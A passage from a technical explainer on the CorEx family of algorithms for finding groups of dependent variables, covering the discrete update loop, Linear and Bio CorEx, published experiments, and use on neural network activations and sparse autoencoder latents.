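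where Gⱼ is the group of variables that belong to factor Yⱼ. The search runs over the groups and over p(yⱼ|x), the probability of each of the factor's k values for each input. It would be simpler on paper to treat all m factors as one large factor, but m two-valued factors have 2ᵐ joint values, and the search soon becomes impossible.

Groups are awkward to search, because a variable is either in a group or out of it and there is no small step between the two. Ver Steeg and Galstyan therefore give every variable i and factor j a membership weight αᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Writing explained total correlation (TC) as a difference of mutual informations, as before, turns the goal into

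maximise Σⱼ [ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ) − I(X;Yⱼ) ]

If the weights are 1 inside a factor's group and 0 outside it, this is the same objective. The last term can refer to all of X because the best factor doesn't depend on variables whose weight is 0.

### The loop

The analyst sets m and k, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give every weight a random value between ½ and 1. For every input, give each factor random probabilities over its k values. These probabilities, p(yⱼ|x), are the input's labels.
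2. Estimate the marginals, the probabilities that involve at most one variable at a time. p(yⱼ) is the average label over all inputs, and p(yⱼ|xᵢ) is the average label over those inputs on which variable i has the value xᵢ.
3. Compute I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ) for every variable and factor from these marginals.
4. Move each weight part of the way towards a new target.
5. Compute new labels for every input from the marginals and the weights.
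6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score no longer changes.

The starting weights break the rule of one factor per variable on purpose, so that every factor begins with a connection to every variable. In the final solution, a variable should have a weight of 1 for the factor that shares the most information with it and 0 for all others. Jumping straight to those values makes the search rough, so step 4 uses a softened maximum as its target:

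α*ᵢⱼ = exp( γ · [ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ) − maxⱼ′ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ′) ] )

new αᵢⱼ = 0.7 · αᵢⱼ + 0.3 · α*ᵢⱼ

The best factor for a variable gets a target of 1, and γ determines how far below 1 the other factors' targets fall. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (Gallagher, Reing and colleagues, 2016) points out that if γ is 0, every target is 1 and all the factors learn the same thing. As γ grows, the rule approaches the strict version with one factor per variable.

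Ver Steeg and Galstyan increase γ as the factors explain more TC, setting it to (1 + 500·T)/H(Xᵢ), where T is the TC that the factor explains so far, in nats. If a factor's information about a variable falls short of the best factor's by 10% of the variable's entropy, its target is 0.90 while it explains no TC and 0.006 once it explains 0.1 nats. The score is a lower bound on TC(X) only in the strict limit, so a value read halfway through a run may not be a valid bound.

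Ver Steeg and Pereyra use the same constants in *corex.py*, the published code for this version. They say that nobody has tested the constants extensively, but that tuning them for each problem does not seem necessary. Their code also adds 0.001 to every count so that no logarithm becomes infinite.

The code's documentation has an example small enough to check by hand. Its four inputs are 00000, 00011, 11100 and 11111, so the first three variables copy one coin flip and the last two copy another. With m = 2, CorEx groups the variables correctly, and Ver Steeg and Pereyra list explained TCs of 1.385 and 0.692 nats. The true values are 1.386 and 0.693, and the added 0.001 causes the difference.

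### Relabelling one input

Step 5 uses the formula

p(yⱼ|x) = (1/Nⱼ(x)) · p(yⱼ) · Πᵢ ( p(yⱼ|xᵢ) / p(yⱼ) )^αᵢⱼ

Each ratio is the factor by which one variable's value raises or lowers the probability of yⱼ. The weight is an exponent, so a weight of 0 turns the ratio into 1 and removes the variable from the calculation. Nⱼ(x) is the sum of the products over the factor's k values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

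Suppose one factor has p(y=1) = 0.5 and three units, each with a weight of 1. p(y=1|xᵢ) is 0.8 when unit i is on and 0.2 when it is off. For y = 1, a unit that is on therefore contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a unit that is off contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For y = 0, a unit that is on contributes 0.4 and a unit that is off contributes 1.6.

| Pattern | Product for y = 1 | Product for y = 0 | N(x) | New p(y=1) |
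|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.512 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.128 | 0.640 | 0.80 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.048 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 2.080 | 0.985 |

Each unit multiplies the odds of y = 1 by 4 if it is on and divides them by 4 if it is off. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for the pattern (1,1,0) and 64 to 1 for (1,1,1). If the third unit's weight fell to 0, both patterns would have odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

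Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into a weighted sum over the variables, and normalising turns the sum back into a probability. Ver Steeg and Galstyan note that this resembles a unit in a neural network, which also applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum.

### Why single-variable marginals are enough

For 1,000 binary units, the best labels can be specified with only 2,001 numbers: p(y=1), and p(y=1|xᵢ) for each unit when it is on and when it is off. A factor could in principle assign any label to any pattern, but a separate label for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns would be impossible to estimate or store.

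To see why, keep the weights fixed and write the objective for one factor as an average over inputs and labels:

E[ Σᵢ αᵢ log( p(y|xᵢ)/p(y) ) − log( p(y|x)/p(y) ) ]

The whole pattern x appears only in the last logarithm, and everything else involves one variable at a time. Ver Steeg and Galstyan, in the 2015 companion paper, set the derivative with respect to p(y|x) to zero, with the condition that the labels for each input add up to 1. The marginals also depend on the labels, but the terms from that dependence cancel. What remains is

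log( p(y|x)/p(y) ) = Σᵢ αᵢ log( p(y|xᵢ)/p(y) ) − log N(x)

which is the relabelling formula in logarithms. It is an exact condition that the best labels must meet.

The algorithm stores labels only for the recorded inputs, so it never considers patterns that do not occur in the data. The number of calculations in each round is proportional to the number of factors times the number of variables times the number of inputs. For 50 factors, 4,000 variables and 10,000 inputs, that product is 2 billion, which is modest for a computer. Methods that learn trees of hidden variables need computation that grows with at least the square of the number of variables, and in some cases with the fifth power. Ver Steeg and Galstyan needed about 12 minutes for a synthetic problem with 20,000 variables, using unoptimised code on a 2012 laptop.

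They also argue that the number of inputs needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of variables. This is true of each marginal by itself, but the relabelling formula sums one term per variable, so small errors in thousands of marginals can accumulate. A wide layer therefore still needs a check for chance structure.

### What the normalising constant measures

N(x) looks like bookkeeping, but the average of its logarithm is the factor's score. Rearranging the last equation gives

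log N(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ log( p(y|xᵢ)/p(y) ) − log( p(y|x)/p(y) )

When the loop has reached a fixed point, meaning that another round would change nothing, the labels and the marginals agree with each other and this equation holds for every input. Averaging over inputs and labels turns each logarithm on the right into a mutual information:

E[log N(x)] = Σᵢ αᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y)

This is the objective for one factor. The algorithm has already computed N(x) to relabel the inputs, so computing the score takes almost no extra work.

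In the three-unit example, the average of log N(x) equals the objective at a fixed point. Suppose Y is a fair coin and each unit independently matches it 80% of the time. This gives the marginals in the example, and the formula returns the correct labels, so this is a fixed point. All three units agree on 52% of inputs, where log N(x) is log 2.08 = 0.732 nats. On the other 48%, one unit differs and log N(x) is log 0.64 = −0.446 nats. The average is 0.167 nats. Each unit has 0.193 nats of mutual information with the factor, and the three together have 0.412, so the objective is 3 × 0.193 − 0.412, which is also 0.167 nats.

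With all weights at 1, N(x) is also the probability of the pattern if the units are independent given Y, divided by its probability if they are unconditionally independent. For the pattern (1,1,1), this is 0.26/0.125 = 2.08.

An analyst can therefore use log N(x) to see which inputs a factor fits. A strongly negative value marks an input that breaks the usual pattern. The documentation of *Bio CorEx*, the successor to the 2014 code, adds a new input, 11101, to the five-variable example. For this input, the first factor's log N(x) is 1.385, as in training. The second factor's is −6.216, because its two variables always agreed in training and now differ. Only the sign of this second value is informative, because its size depends on the 0.001 in the code. Without the 0.001, it would be minus infinity.

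In the companion paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan fitted a later version to 15 years of monthly returns for 388 companies and summed log N(x) over the factors for each month. The 2008 crash was the most unusual event of the decade by this measure. The *Bio CorEx* documentation warns that the paper's finance results do not reproduce with a line later added to the code to avoid numerical errors, so anyone repeating the analysis has to remove that line.

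The 2014 paper's appendix has a minus sign before log N(x) in the score, but the companion paper's derivation and the published code both use a plus sign.

### Local optima and restarts

Ver Steeg and Galstyan prove that, with the weights fixed, the loop never lowers the objective and always settles at a fixed point. The objective contains three sets of quantities: p(y), p(xᵢ|y) and p(y|x). Each update optimizes one set while holding the others fixed, and the objective cannot exceed TC(X). The proof does not cover changes to the weights, which can lower the objective. In the companion paper, the loop stops when new weights have brought no improvement over ten rounds.

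The fixed point may not be the best one. For example, if every input starts with the same label, every ratio in the relabelling formula is 1, so the labels never change and the score stays at 0. Starting with random labels avoids this case.

Other poor fixed points are harder to avoid. Suppose three units copy one coin, five units copy a second, independent coin, and the analyst asks for one two-valued factor. The best factor follows the second coin and explains 4 bits. A factor that follows the first coin explains only 2 bits, but the loop does not change it. The five other units contain no information about this factor, so their ratios are all 1, and relabelling reproduces the same labels. The algorithm would have to change the labels of about half the inputs at once to reach the better factor.

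The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times from different random starts and keep the run with the highest score. This needs no labels or other outside information, because each run's score is a lower bound on the same TC(X), so the highest is the tightest. Ver Steeg and Pereyra recommend repeated runs in their code but had not implemented them, so a user of the 2014 version has to write the loop. R Documentation's *biocorex*, the manual for an R translation of the successor code, suggests about 25 runs for more trustworthy results. If several runs have nearly the same score but group the variables differently, the data do not favour one grouping, and keeping only the top-scoring run would hide this.

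### How many factors, and how many values

Setting m too high does little harm, because CorEx leaves surplus factors unused. Ver Steeg and Pereyra advise users to check how much TC each factor explains and fit a smaller model if some values are close to 0. In 2014, Ver Steeg and Galstyan treated a variable as unrelated to its factor if their mutual information was less than 5% of the smaller of their entropies.

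If m is too low, the loop either merges groups or misses some of them. Gallagher and colleagues suggest raising m until further factors add little to the total. The companion paper includes a synthetic test with four hidden coins, 100 noisy copies of each, and 100 samples. The lower bound came within 1% of the true TC after three rounds, so more factors, or factors with more values, could add almost nothing. With real data the true TC is unknown, so an analyst can see only that the total levels off.

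Pepke and Ver Steeg (2017), in *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation*, found that the score for tumour data rose and then fell as the number of factors, m, increased. The best possible score cannot fall as m increases, because the extra factors can stay unused. The decline must therefore come from the search, or from the approximate weights in the later version of CorEx they used. They chose 200 factors for 5,371 genes because each run already took about two days, although more factors would have scored higher.

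Pepke and Ver Steeg set k to three instead of two, with the values roughly corresponding to low, neutral and high expression of a group of genes. They found this enough to capture the relationships without making the estimates unreliable. A higher k divides the same inputs among more values, so each marginal is estimated from fewer inputs.

### Stacking layers

The factors may depend on one another, so the analyst can run CorEx again to look for higher-level factors that explain this dependence. The data for the second run is a table of the most likely value of every Yⱼ for each input. Using only the most likely values discards the uncertainty in the labels, but Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that most of the factors they learned were nearly deterministic, so this lost little information.

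The companion paper shows how much each layer contributes. Because the algorithm computes each factor separately from the input, the information that all the factors together share with X is

I(X;Y) = Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X) − TC(Y)

Substituting this into the formula for explained TC splits TC(X) into three parts:

TC(X) = L(X;Y) + TC(Y) + TC(X|Y)

where L(X;Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X)

L is the layer's contribution, TC(Y) is the dependence among its factors, and TC(X|Y) is the dependence that the factors leave unexplained. Raising L is equivalent to lowering the sum of the other two terms, which is the condition for flipping the arrows. The 2014 objective replaces I(Xᵢ;Y) with the information Xᵢ shares with its one assigned factor, so it is a lower bound on L.

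A second layer Y² repeats the split on TC(Y¹), a third repeats it on TC(Y²), and so on. Dropping the unexplained remainders leaves a lower bound:

TC(X) ≥ L(X;Y¹) + L(Y¹;Y²) + L(Y²;Y³) + …

Each layer adds one term to the bound. If the term is close to 0, the layer has found no dependence in the layer below. Ver Steeg recommends adding layers only until the bound stops rising.

Suppose three units copy one fair coin, three copy another, and the coins agree on 90% of inputs. The first layer finds the two coins and contributes 6 − 2 = 4 bits to the lower bound on TC. The coins share 0.53 bits of information. A second layer with a single factor can explain this by copying either coin, which raises the bound to 4.53 bits, the true TC. If the coins were independent, the second layer would add nothing.

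There is also an upper bound, for discrete variables and a hierarchy with a single factor at the top. It equals the lower bound plus the uncertainty about every variable that remains for someone who knows the layer above it:

TC(X) ≤ lower bound + Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y¹) + Σⱼ H(Y¹ⱼ|Y²) + …

In the coin example, the first layer determines every unit, but the top factor copies one coin and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. The upper bound is therefore 5 bits. If each layer completely determined the one below it, the two bounds would be equal, which would show that the hierarchy had captured all of the TC.

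The upper bound is almost useless when the variables are noisy. The three units that match their factor 80% of the time have a TC of 0.167 nats, and the lower bound equals this exactly. The upper bound is 1.67 nats, which is ten times as high and exceeds even 1.39 nats, the maximum TC for any three binary units. In practice, the lower bound determines when to stop.

### The 2014 experiments

Ver Steeg and Galstyan first tested the algorithm on synthetic trees with a known structure. Each tree had a root, eight hidden factors below it, and c observed variables below each factor. Each hidden factor matched the root with probability 2/3. Each observed variable copied its factor's value with probability 2/c and was otherwise set to a third symbol meaning "erased". So on average, only two variables per group showed the factor's value in each sample, regardless of group size. The tests used twice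 as many samples as variables, with a minimum of 200 samples.

The adjusted Rand index measured how well each method recovered the groups, with 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. With few variables, all the methods did fairly well. As the number grew, only CorEx continued to recover the groups. Independent component analysis (ICA) and hierarchical clustering came next. This supports the claim that CorEx can combine weak evidence from many variables. However, the test suited CorEx because every observed variable depended on one factor. Several competing methods also ran with default settings, and the comparison left out specialised methods for learning trees because they scaled too poorly.

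The paper also reports that CorEx recovered the hidden factors' values perfectly. This cannot be true of every sample, because all the variables in a large group are erased about 13% of the time, and the only clue to the factor's value is then its weak link to the other groups.

The second test was the personality survey, where CorEx recovered the five intended groups exactly and ICA came closest among the other methods. Ver Steeg and Galstyan say that CorEx determined the number of groups by itself. The example command for this survey in the *Bio CorEx* documentation sets five factors in advance, so running it tests the grouping but not whether CorEx can find the number of groups.

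For the third test, Ver Steeg and Galstyan used DNA from 952 people of varied ancestry, recorded as 4,170 variables, each for a single-letter difference in the genome. CorEx received no other information about the people. Each two-valued factor divides the people into two sets, which they compared with known demographic groups. One first-layer factor matched Oceania perfectly, and others came close to matching the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa and gender. Three second-layer factors corresponded to broader regions, one of which combined China, Japan, Oceania and the Americas. The gender factor shared too little with the others to join a larger group. Comparing many factors with several labels makes partial matches by chance more likely, but chance probably doesn't explain the perfect match with Oceania.

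The largest test used 18,846 posts from twenty internet newsgroups. Each of the 10,000 most frequent words was a variable, and most variables showed only whether the word was present in a post. For the 1,000 most common words, a third value marked above-average use. Ver Steeg and Galstyan fitted the first layer in two stages. They used 100 factors to divide the words into large groups, then ran CorEx again within each group and discarded the original 100. This gave 326 first-layer factors, with layers of 50, 10 and 1 above them.

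Most factors were active in only about 1% of posts, far fewer than a newsgroup contains. The researchers therefore mainly reported precision, the share of a factor's active posts that had a given label. One factor had perfect precision for the for-sale newsgroup and picked out sales of comic books, but stayed inactive when people discussed comics elsewhere. Another matched the cryptography group with 90% precision and covered 55% of its posts. Others grouped function words, such as "he", "his" and "him".

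Three factors perfectly matched individual authors, who ended their posts with long quotations that the signature filter missed. The factors responded to posts by these authors, not to posts that mentioned their names. Another factor identified every post that contained an image encoded as text, because the encoding produced the same odd short strings each time. When Ver Steeg and Galstyan ranked all the factors by a normalised version of explained TC, these four factors and the best topic factors all appeared in the top 20.

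Signatures rank so high because exact repetition produces a high explained TC. If ten words always appear together in 1% of posts and never elsewhere, they have a TC of 0.73 bits. Ten words about a topic that 5% of posts discuss have a TC of only 0.23 bits if each word independently appears in 30% of those posts and in 1% of the rest. An analyst who records a language model's activations on text with repeated headers or licence notices should therefore expect some of the strongest factors to reflect that repeated text.

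## Choosing a version for continuous, sparse or noisy activations

The 2014 algorithm requires activations to be cut into discrete levels, which loses information. Two of the ten Gaussian units in the earlier example share 0.263 nats of mutual information, but this falls to 0.10 nats if the analyst records only whether each unit is above or below its mean. Later versions of CorEx either accept continuous activations directly or make the discrete calculation fast enough for very wide layers in which most units are inactive.

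### Linear CorEx

Kerby and colleagues used Linear CorEx on the hidden layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its factors are weighted sums of the activations plus noise:

Y = WX + ε

For n units and m factors, W is an m-by-n table of weights, and ε adds independent Gaussian noise to each factor. The method first shifts and scales every unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then treats the units and factors as jointly Gaussian. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, choose the weights that

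minimise TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) + Σᵢ Qᵢ

The first two terms make up the condition for flipping the arrows. Qᵢ penalizes solutions in which unit i depends on several factors.

Without the penalties, the solution would not be unique. For example, twenty units might form two groups of ten, where each group has its own factor and the same correlations as in the earlier example. The factors Y₁ and Y₂ bring the first two terms to zero. So do (Y₁ + Y₂)/√2 and (Y₁ − Y₂)/√2, which are also independent and contain the same information. But every unit has a correlation of about 0.57 (up to sign) with both mixed factors, so an analyst looking at them one at a time would not see the two groups. The code documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Latent Factor Models Based on Linear Total Correlation Explanation (CorEx)* calls this problem synergy, because predicting a single unit requires combining information from all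 the factors.

### A test for one factor per unit

Ver Steeg and colleagues call a model modular if its factors are independent and each unit depends on only one of them. They prove that a joint Gaussian distribution over X and Y is modular if and only if

TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = 0, and TC(Y|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i

The added condition means that learning one unit's activation must not make the factors dependent on one another. A unit with two factors violates it. If the unit's activation is the sum of two independent factors plus noise, and that activation is known to be 5, a high value for one factor makes a low value for the other more likely.

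Suppose a unit and two independent factors are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and the unit has correlations R₁ and R₂ with the factors. Given the unit's activation, the covariance between the factors is −R₁R₂, which is zero only if R₁ or R₂ is zero. The condition therefore allows each unit to correlate with at most one factor. For the mixed factors in the twenty-unit example, TC(Y|Xᵢ) is 0.125 nats for every unit.

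The theorem does not extend to all distributions. For example, a four-valued variable that records the results of two independent coin flips has two factors, but the condition still holds because the variable's value determines both results, leaving no dependence between them.

### From the objective to a calculation

The first two terms of the objective are easier to handle after some rearranging. Linear CorEx computes each factor separately from X, so

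TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y) + Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X) − H(X)

H(X) does not depend on the weights, so the optimization can leave it out. The first sum adds up the uncertainty that remains about each unit given the factors, and the second adds up the information each factor contains about the layer. In the ten-unit example, adding the factor lowers the total by 3.64 nats, which is the factor's explained TC.

For Gaussian variables, both sums reduce to logarithms of variances, apart from constants:

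Σᵢ ½ log E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²] + Σⱼ ½ log E[Yⱼ²]

Here μᵢ is the best prediction of unit i from all the factors. Rescaling a factor does not change the information in it, so the formula fixes its noise variance at 1. A factor whose weights are all zero then has a variance of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so unused factors add nothing to the formula, as in the 2014 version. Ver Steeg and colleagues suggest raising m until the model's fit stops improving noticeably.

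Computing μᵢ requires inverting a matrix at every step, which is slow. Ver Steeg and colleagues replace it with νᵢ, the prediction that would be correct if TC(Y|Xᵢ) were zero:

νᵢ = (1/(1 + rᵢ)) · Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ · Yⱼ/√E[Yⱼ²]

where Rⱼᵢ is the correlation between factor j and unit i, Bⱼᵢ = Rⱼᵢ/(1 − Rⱼᵢ²), and rᵢ = Σⱼ RⱼᵢBⱼᵢ

If a unit correlates with only one factor, νᵢ simplifies to the correlation times the standardised factor, which is also the best prediction. If a unit correlates with several factors, νᵢ is generally less accurate than μᵢ. Ver Steeg and colleagues define the penalty as the cost of this loss of accuracy:

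Qᵢ = ½ log ( E[(Xᵢ − νᵢ)²] / E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²] )

It is never negative, because no prediction from the factors has a smaller average squared error than μᵢ, and it is zero for modular models. Adding it to the objective cancels every term that contains μᵢ, which leaves

minimise Σᵢ ½ log E[(Xᵢ − νᵢ)²] + Σⱼ ½ log E[Yⱼ²]

In the twenty-unit example, the two group factors have no penalty. The mixed factors have a penalty of about 0.05 nats per unit, or 1 nat in total, so the solution that separates the groups now scores better.

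As in the 2014 algorithm, doubling the width of a layer doubles the computation per step. The method uses only the correlations that involve factors, so it never builds the full table of correlations between units. Ver Steeg and colleagues found that a graphics processor made training up to ten times faster.

The algorithm starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent, which may not find the best solution. Ver Steeg and colleagues were surprised that it found weak correlations in noisy data more reliably than very strong ones with little noise. They suspect that nearly noiseless data create sharp local optima. They therefore mix noise into the data at first, train, and repeat with less noise each time until none is left. The noise in the first round multiplies every correlation between units by 0.64. This procedure matters for trained networks because they often contain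 units that nearly duplicate one another.

After training, an analyst can assign each unit to the factor with which it shares the most information. The fitted model need not be exactly modular. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019), a follow-up that fits Linear CorEx to successive time periods, describes the result as approximately modular. A unit can therefore keep a weaker link to another factor, which its main assignment does not show.

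Linear CorEx detects only dependence that appears in correlations, so it misses the earlier examples of exclusive-or and of a unit that outputs another's square. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* reports that the method also works on non-Gaussian data. On such data, the groups may still be useful, but the TC values describe a Gaussian approximation and may differ considerably from the true ones. Ver Steeg and colleagues mention a nonlinear version of CorEx, but it lacks the penalty for non-modular solutions.

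### Why more units can help

Most statistical methods need more data as the number of variables grows. Linear CorEx can benefit from extra variables if they depend on the same factors, because each one gives another noisy reading of a factor. If k units share one factor and have independent noise, together they determine this share of the factor's variance:

k·s / (1 + k·s)

Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance a unit gets from the factor divided by the variance of its noise. In the ten-unit example, where the pairwise correlation is 0.64, s is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. One unit determines 64% of the factor's variance, ten determine 94.7%, and a hundred determine 99.4%. Adding units helps more when the signal is weak. With s at 0.1, ten units determine only 50%, a hundred determine 91%, and a thousand determine 99%.

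Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2017), in *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*, derived a lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs to recover the groups. If the number of factors stays fixed and the number of variables grows, the bound falls towards

2(1 − e) · log m / log(1 + s(1 − 1/m))

where e is the permitted probability of error. For 64 factors, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and an error probability of 1%, this limit is about 88 samples. With only 576 variables, or nine per factor, the full bound is about 300. These numbers are minimums, so they do not guarantee that any practical method succeeds with so few samples.

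Ver Steeg and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with the same 64 factors and signal-to-noise ratio, using 300 samples and varying the number of variables. They compared Linear CorEx with k-means, principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), factor analysis and several other methods, and scored the groups each method found with the adjusted Rand index. Two variables in the same group had a correlation of only about 0.09, while chance correlations in 300 samples are typically around 0.06, so individual pairs gave little evidence about the groups. A few methods improved slightly as the number of variables grew, but only Linear CorEx came close to recovering the groups perfectly.

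Two further tests used data that broke linear CorEx's assumption of a modular model. One mixed each factor with two others, which made the factors correlated. The other added random links, so that each variable had on average one extra factor. Linear CorEx still improved as the number of variables grew. These tests are relevant to neural networks because their units often respond to several things, but each variable in the tests still had one main factor that carried the most information about it.

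A wider layer may not show the same benefit, because extra units help only if they depend on factors the other units already share, and a wider network may use its extra units to represent new things. Better recovery of the factors also does not remove the upward bias in a raw TC estimate for a wide layer.

### Covariance estimates and brain scans

A fitted Linear CorEx model also predicts the correlation between every pair of variables, so researchers can check its predictions on new data. Ver Steeg and colleagues measured how probable new samples were under the covariances that Linear CorEx and competing methods estimated. One competitor, the graphical lasso, assumes that most pairs of variables have no direct link once all the other variables are known. Another, the Ledoit–Wolf method, pulls the measured covariances towards a simpler pattern to reduce the effect of chance.

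In synthetic data with 8 groups of 16 variables or 32 groups of 4, Linear CorEx was usually best. It did slightly worse than the best alternative when the groups were small and there were 16 samples or fewer. Ver Steeg and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on weekly returns for 1,491 American companies from 2000 to 2017. They trained each method on recent weeks and tested it on the following 26, and Linear CorEx consistently performed best. A separate fit to 156 weeks produced factors whose top companies belonged to recognisable industries, such as homebuilding, electric utilities and semiconductors, and separated large banks on the New York Stock Exchange from small ones on NASDAQ.

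The broadest comparison covered 51 public datasets, each with 100 to 11,000 variables and fewer samples than variables. Ver Steeg and colleagues selected the datasets by fixed rules to avoid picking favourable cases. Linear CorEx scored best on 32 and Ledoit–Wolf on 18. The standard graphical lasso was too slow, so they used a faster version with a narrow range of settings, which they say may have hurt its results. The comparison with Ledoit–Wolf is therefore more informative. It suggests that shared factors describe many real datasets well, but a model can predict correlations accurately even if its factors don't correspond to anything real.

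Ver Steeg and colleagues also used Linear CorEx to fit 100 factors to 518 brain images from a single session with one person. Each image had 148,262 small volumes called voxels, so a full correlation table would have contained about 11 billion distinct pairs, but Linear CorEx did not need to build one. Of the three groups they show, one was a nearly continuous block of the right medial temporal cortex, and another covered matching regions on both sides of the brain. The third included parts of the left parietal and frontal cortex and the right cerebellum, and it matched a memory and reasoning network from earlier research.

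Ver Steeg and colleagues blurred the images before fitting so that neighbouring voxels became more alike. Training without this step was unstable, and they suspected that it needed more samples. Blurring makes continuous blocks more likely, so the group spread across distant regions is better evidence that the method found real structure than a continuous block would be. An ordinary fully connected layer has no spatial arrangement to blur, so an analyst with 500 inputs and 100,000 units could not use the same remedy.

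### Bio CorEx

Bio CorEx keeps the discrete factors of the original algorithm but accepts continuous variables. Its designers built it for biological data, although Ver Steeg says that nothing in the code is specific to biology. In the 2015 paper behind it, Ver Steeg and Galstyan replace the table of probabilities for each variable with bell curves. For every value of a factor, a variable has its own mean and standard deviation. Bayes' rule then supplies the ratio that the relabelling formula needs:

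p(yⱼ|xᵢ) / p(yⱼ) = p(xᵢ|yⱼ) / p(xᵢ)

Suppose a unit's activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 2 when a factor is on and 0 when it is off. An activation of 1 doesn't change the odds that the factor is on, an activation of 1.5 multiplies them by 2.7, and an activation of 3 multiplies them by 55. Binarizing the activation at a threshold of 1 would treat 1.5 and 3 as the same.

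The standard deviations can also differ between a factor's values. Bio CorEx can therefore find a group of units that all vary more widely on some inputs than on others, even if the units are uncorrelated, whereas Linear CorEx cannot. However, bell curves fit poorly when a unit outputs exactly zero for most inputs, as many units do in networks that set negative activations to zero. If a unit is always zero when a factor is off, its standard deviation is then zero, and the bell curve formula divides by zero unless the code imposes a minimum.

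Bio CorEx also lets a variable belong to several factors. It sets the weights with a heuristic that counts correct predictions. For each input, the algorithm checks which factors' values it could have predicted correctly from the variable alone. It ranks the factors by their number of correct predictions, then counts a correct prediction towards a factor's weight only if the predictions for all higher-ranked factors were wrong on that input. If a variable predicts its best factor correctly on 90% of inputs, that factor has a weight of 0.9 and all the others together have at most 0.1. This avoids counting the same information twice, but it can give a second factor a low weight even when the variable really belongs to it.

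Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested the heuristic on 400 variables in four groups. Three groups contained noisy copies of independent coins, and the fourth contained noisy copies of the sum of two of those coins. From 100 samples, the method correctly linked the fourth group to both coins. In their stock-market data, the retailer Target had the largest overlap, with strong links to both a group of department stores and a group of home-improvement shops.

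*Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology* applied CorEx to 5,676 genes in 1,082 patients and described each patient with 200 binary factors. A gene could belong to several groups because genes often have several functions. The same argument applies to units in a neural network.

The relabelling formula can in principle handle missing values easily, because it multiplies one ratio per variable and can leave out the ratio for any variable whose value is missing. Recorded activations are rarely incomplete, but an analyst may want to add columns for human labels that exist for only some inputs. Linear CorEx is less suitable for this, because its code fills in missing values only by a method its documentation calls naive.

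For small samples, Bio CorEx uses Bayesian smoothing when it estimates marginals, which Ver Steeg says reduces spurious correlations. He also reports that its gene groups had four times as much enrichment for known biological functions as those from standard approaches. Pepke and Ver Steeg found the tumour subtypes from an earlier study among their higher-level factors, with finer gene groups below them.

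Kerby and colleagues compared Linear CorEx and Bio CorEx on synthetic Gaussian data with known groups, drawn from two clusters that shared most of their groups. They measured how well each version recovered the groups by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With 20 samples in total, Linear CorEx scored 0.74 when the clusters had the same mean and 0.80 when their means were far apart, while Bio CorEx scored 0.63 and 0.67, respectively. With 2,000 samples, Linear CorEx scored 0.89 and 0.86 in the same two conditions, and Bio CorEx scored 0.87 and 0.77.

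Bio CorEx did better in one of the cases where the clusters had no groups in common, scoring 0.65 against Linear CorEx's 0.61 with 2,000 samples and equal means. A mixture of clusters with different correlations is not Gaussian, which may explain the difference. Linear CorEx was also much faster, and Kerby and colleagues used it for the rest of their work. They acknowledge that Gaussian data may have favoured it. Even so, given the results with 20 samples, it is worth trying Linear CorEx before choosing Bio CorEx for a small sample.

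### The topic version for sparse data

Gallagher and colleagues adapted the discrete algorithm to text, where each variable records whether a word appears in a document. Most words are absent from most documents, but the original algorithm performs a calculation for every absent word. Their version instead starts from the result for an empty document and corrects it for each word present.

The correction comes from splitting the logarithm of each ratio into two parts:

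log( p(xᵢ|y)/p(xᵢ) ) = log( p(Xᵢ=0|y)/p(Xᵢ=0) ) + xᵢ · log( p(Xᵢ=1|y)·p(Xᵢ=0) / (p(Xᵢ=0|y)·p(Xᵢ=1)) )

The first part does not depend on the document, so the algorithm can sum it over all words once. The second part is zero whenever xᵢ is zero. In the earlier example with three units, each unit multiplied a factor's odds by 4 when it was on and divided them by 4 when it was off. If all three are off, the odds are 1 to 64. Each unit that is on multiplies those odds by 16, so two active units give 4 to 1, the same answer as before.

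The same method could suit a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of mostly inactive units called latents. Suppose an SAE has 50,000 latents and each of 10,000 inputs activates 50 of them. Only 500,000 of the table's 500 million entries are then nonzero. The computation for each factor grows with the number of nonzero entries plus the numbers of inputs and latents, 560,000 in all, so it could be almost 900 times less than for the full table. On text, Gallagher and colleagues found the new version faster by orders of magnitude. Ver Steeg says it works for any binary data and can handle hundreds of thousands of variables if the data are sparse enough.

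The topic version uses only whether each SAE latent is active, so its factors cannot reflect any information in a latent's strength, such as how certain the network is. Rare latents are also a problem because they add little to total correlation (TC). Ten latents that always appear together on 1 input in 1,000 have a TC of only 0.10 bits, compared with 0.73 bits if they appear on 1 input in 100. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, the rarer group would be active only about ten times. Finding such groups requires many inputs and looking beyond the highest-ranked factors.

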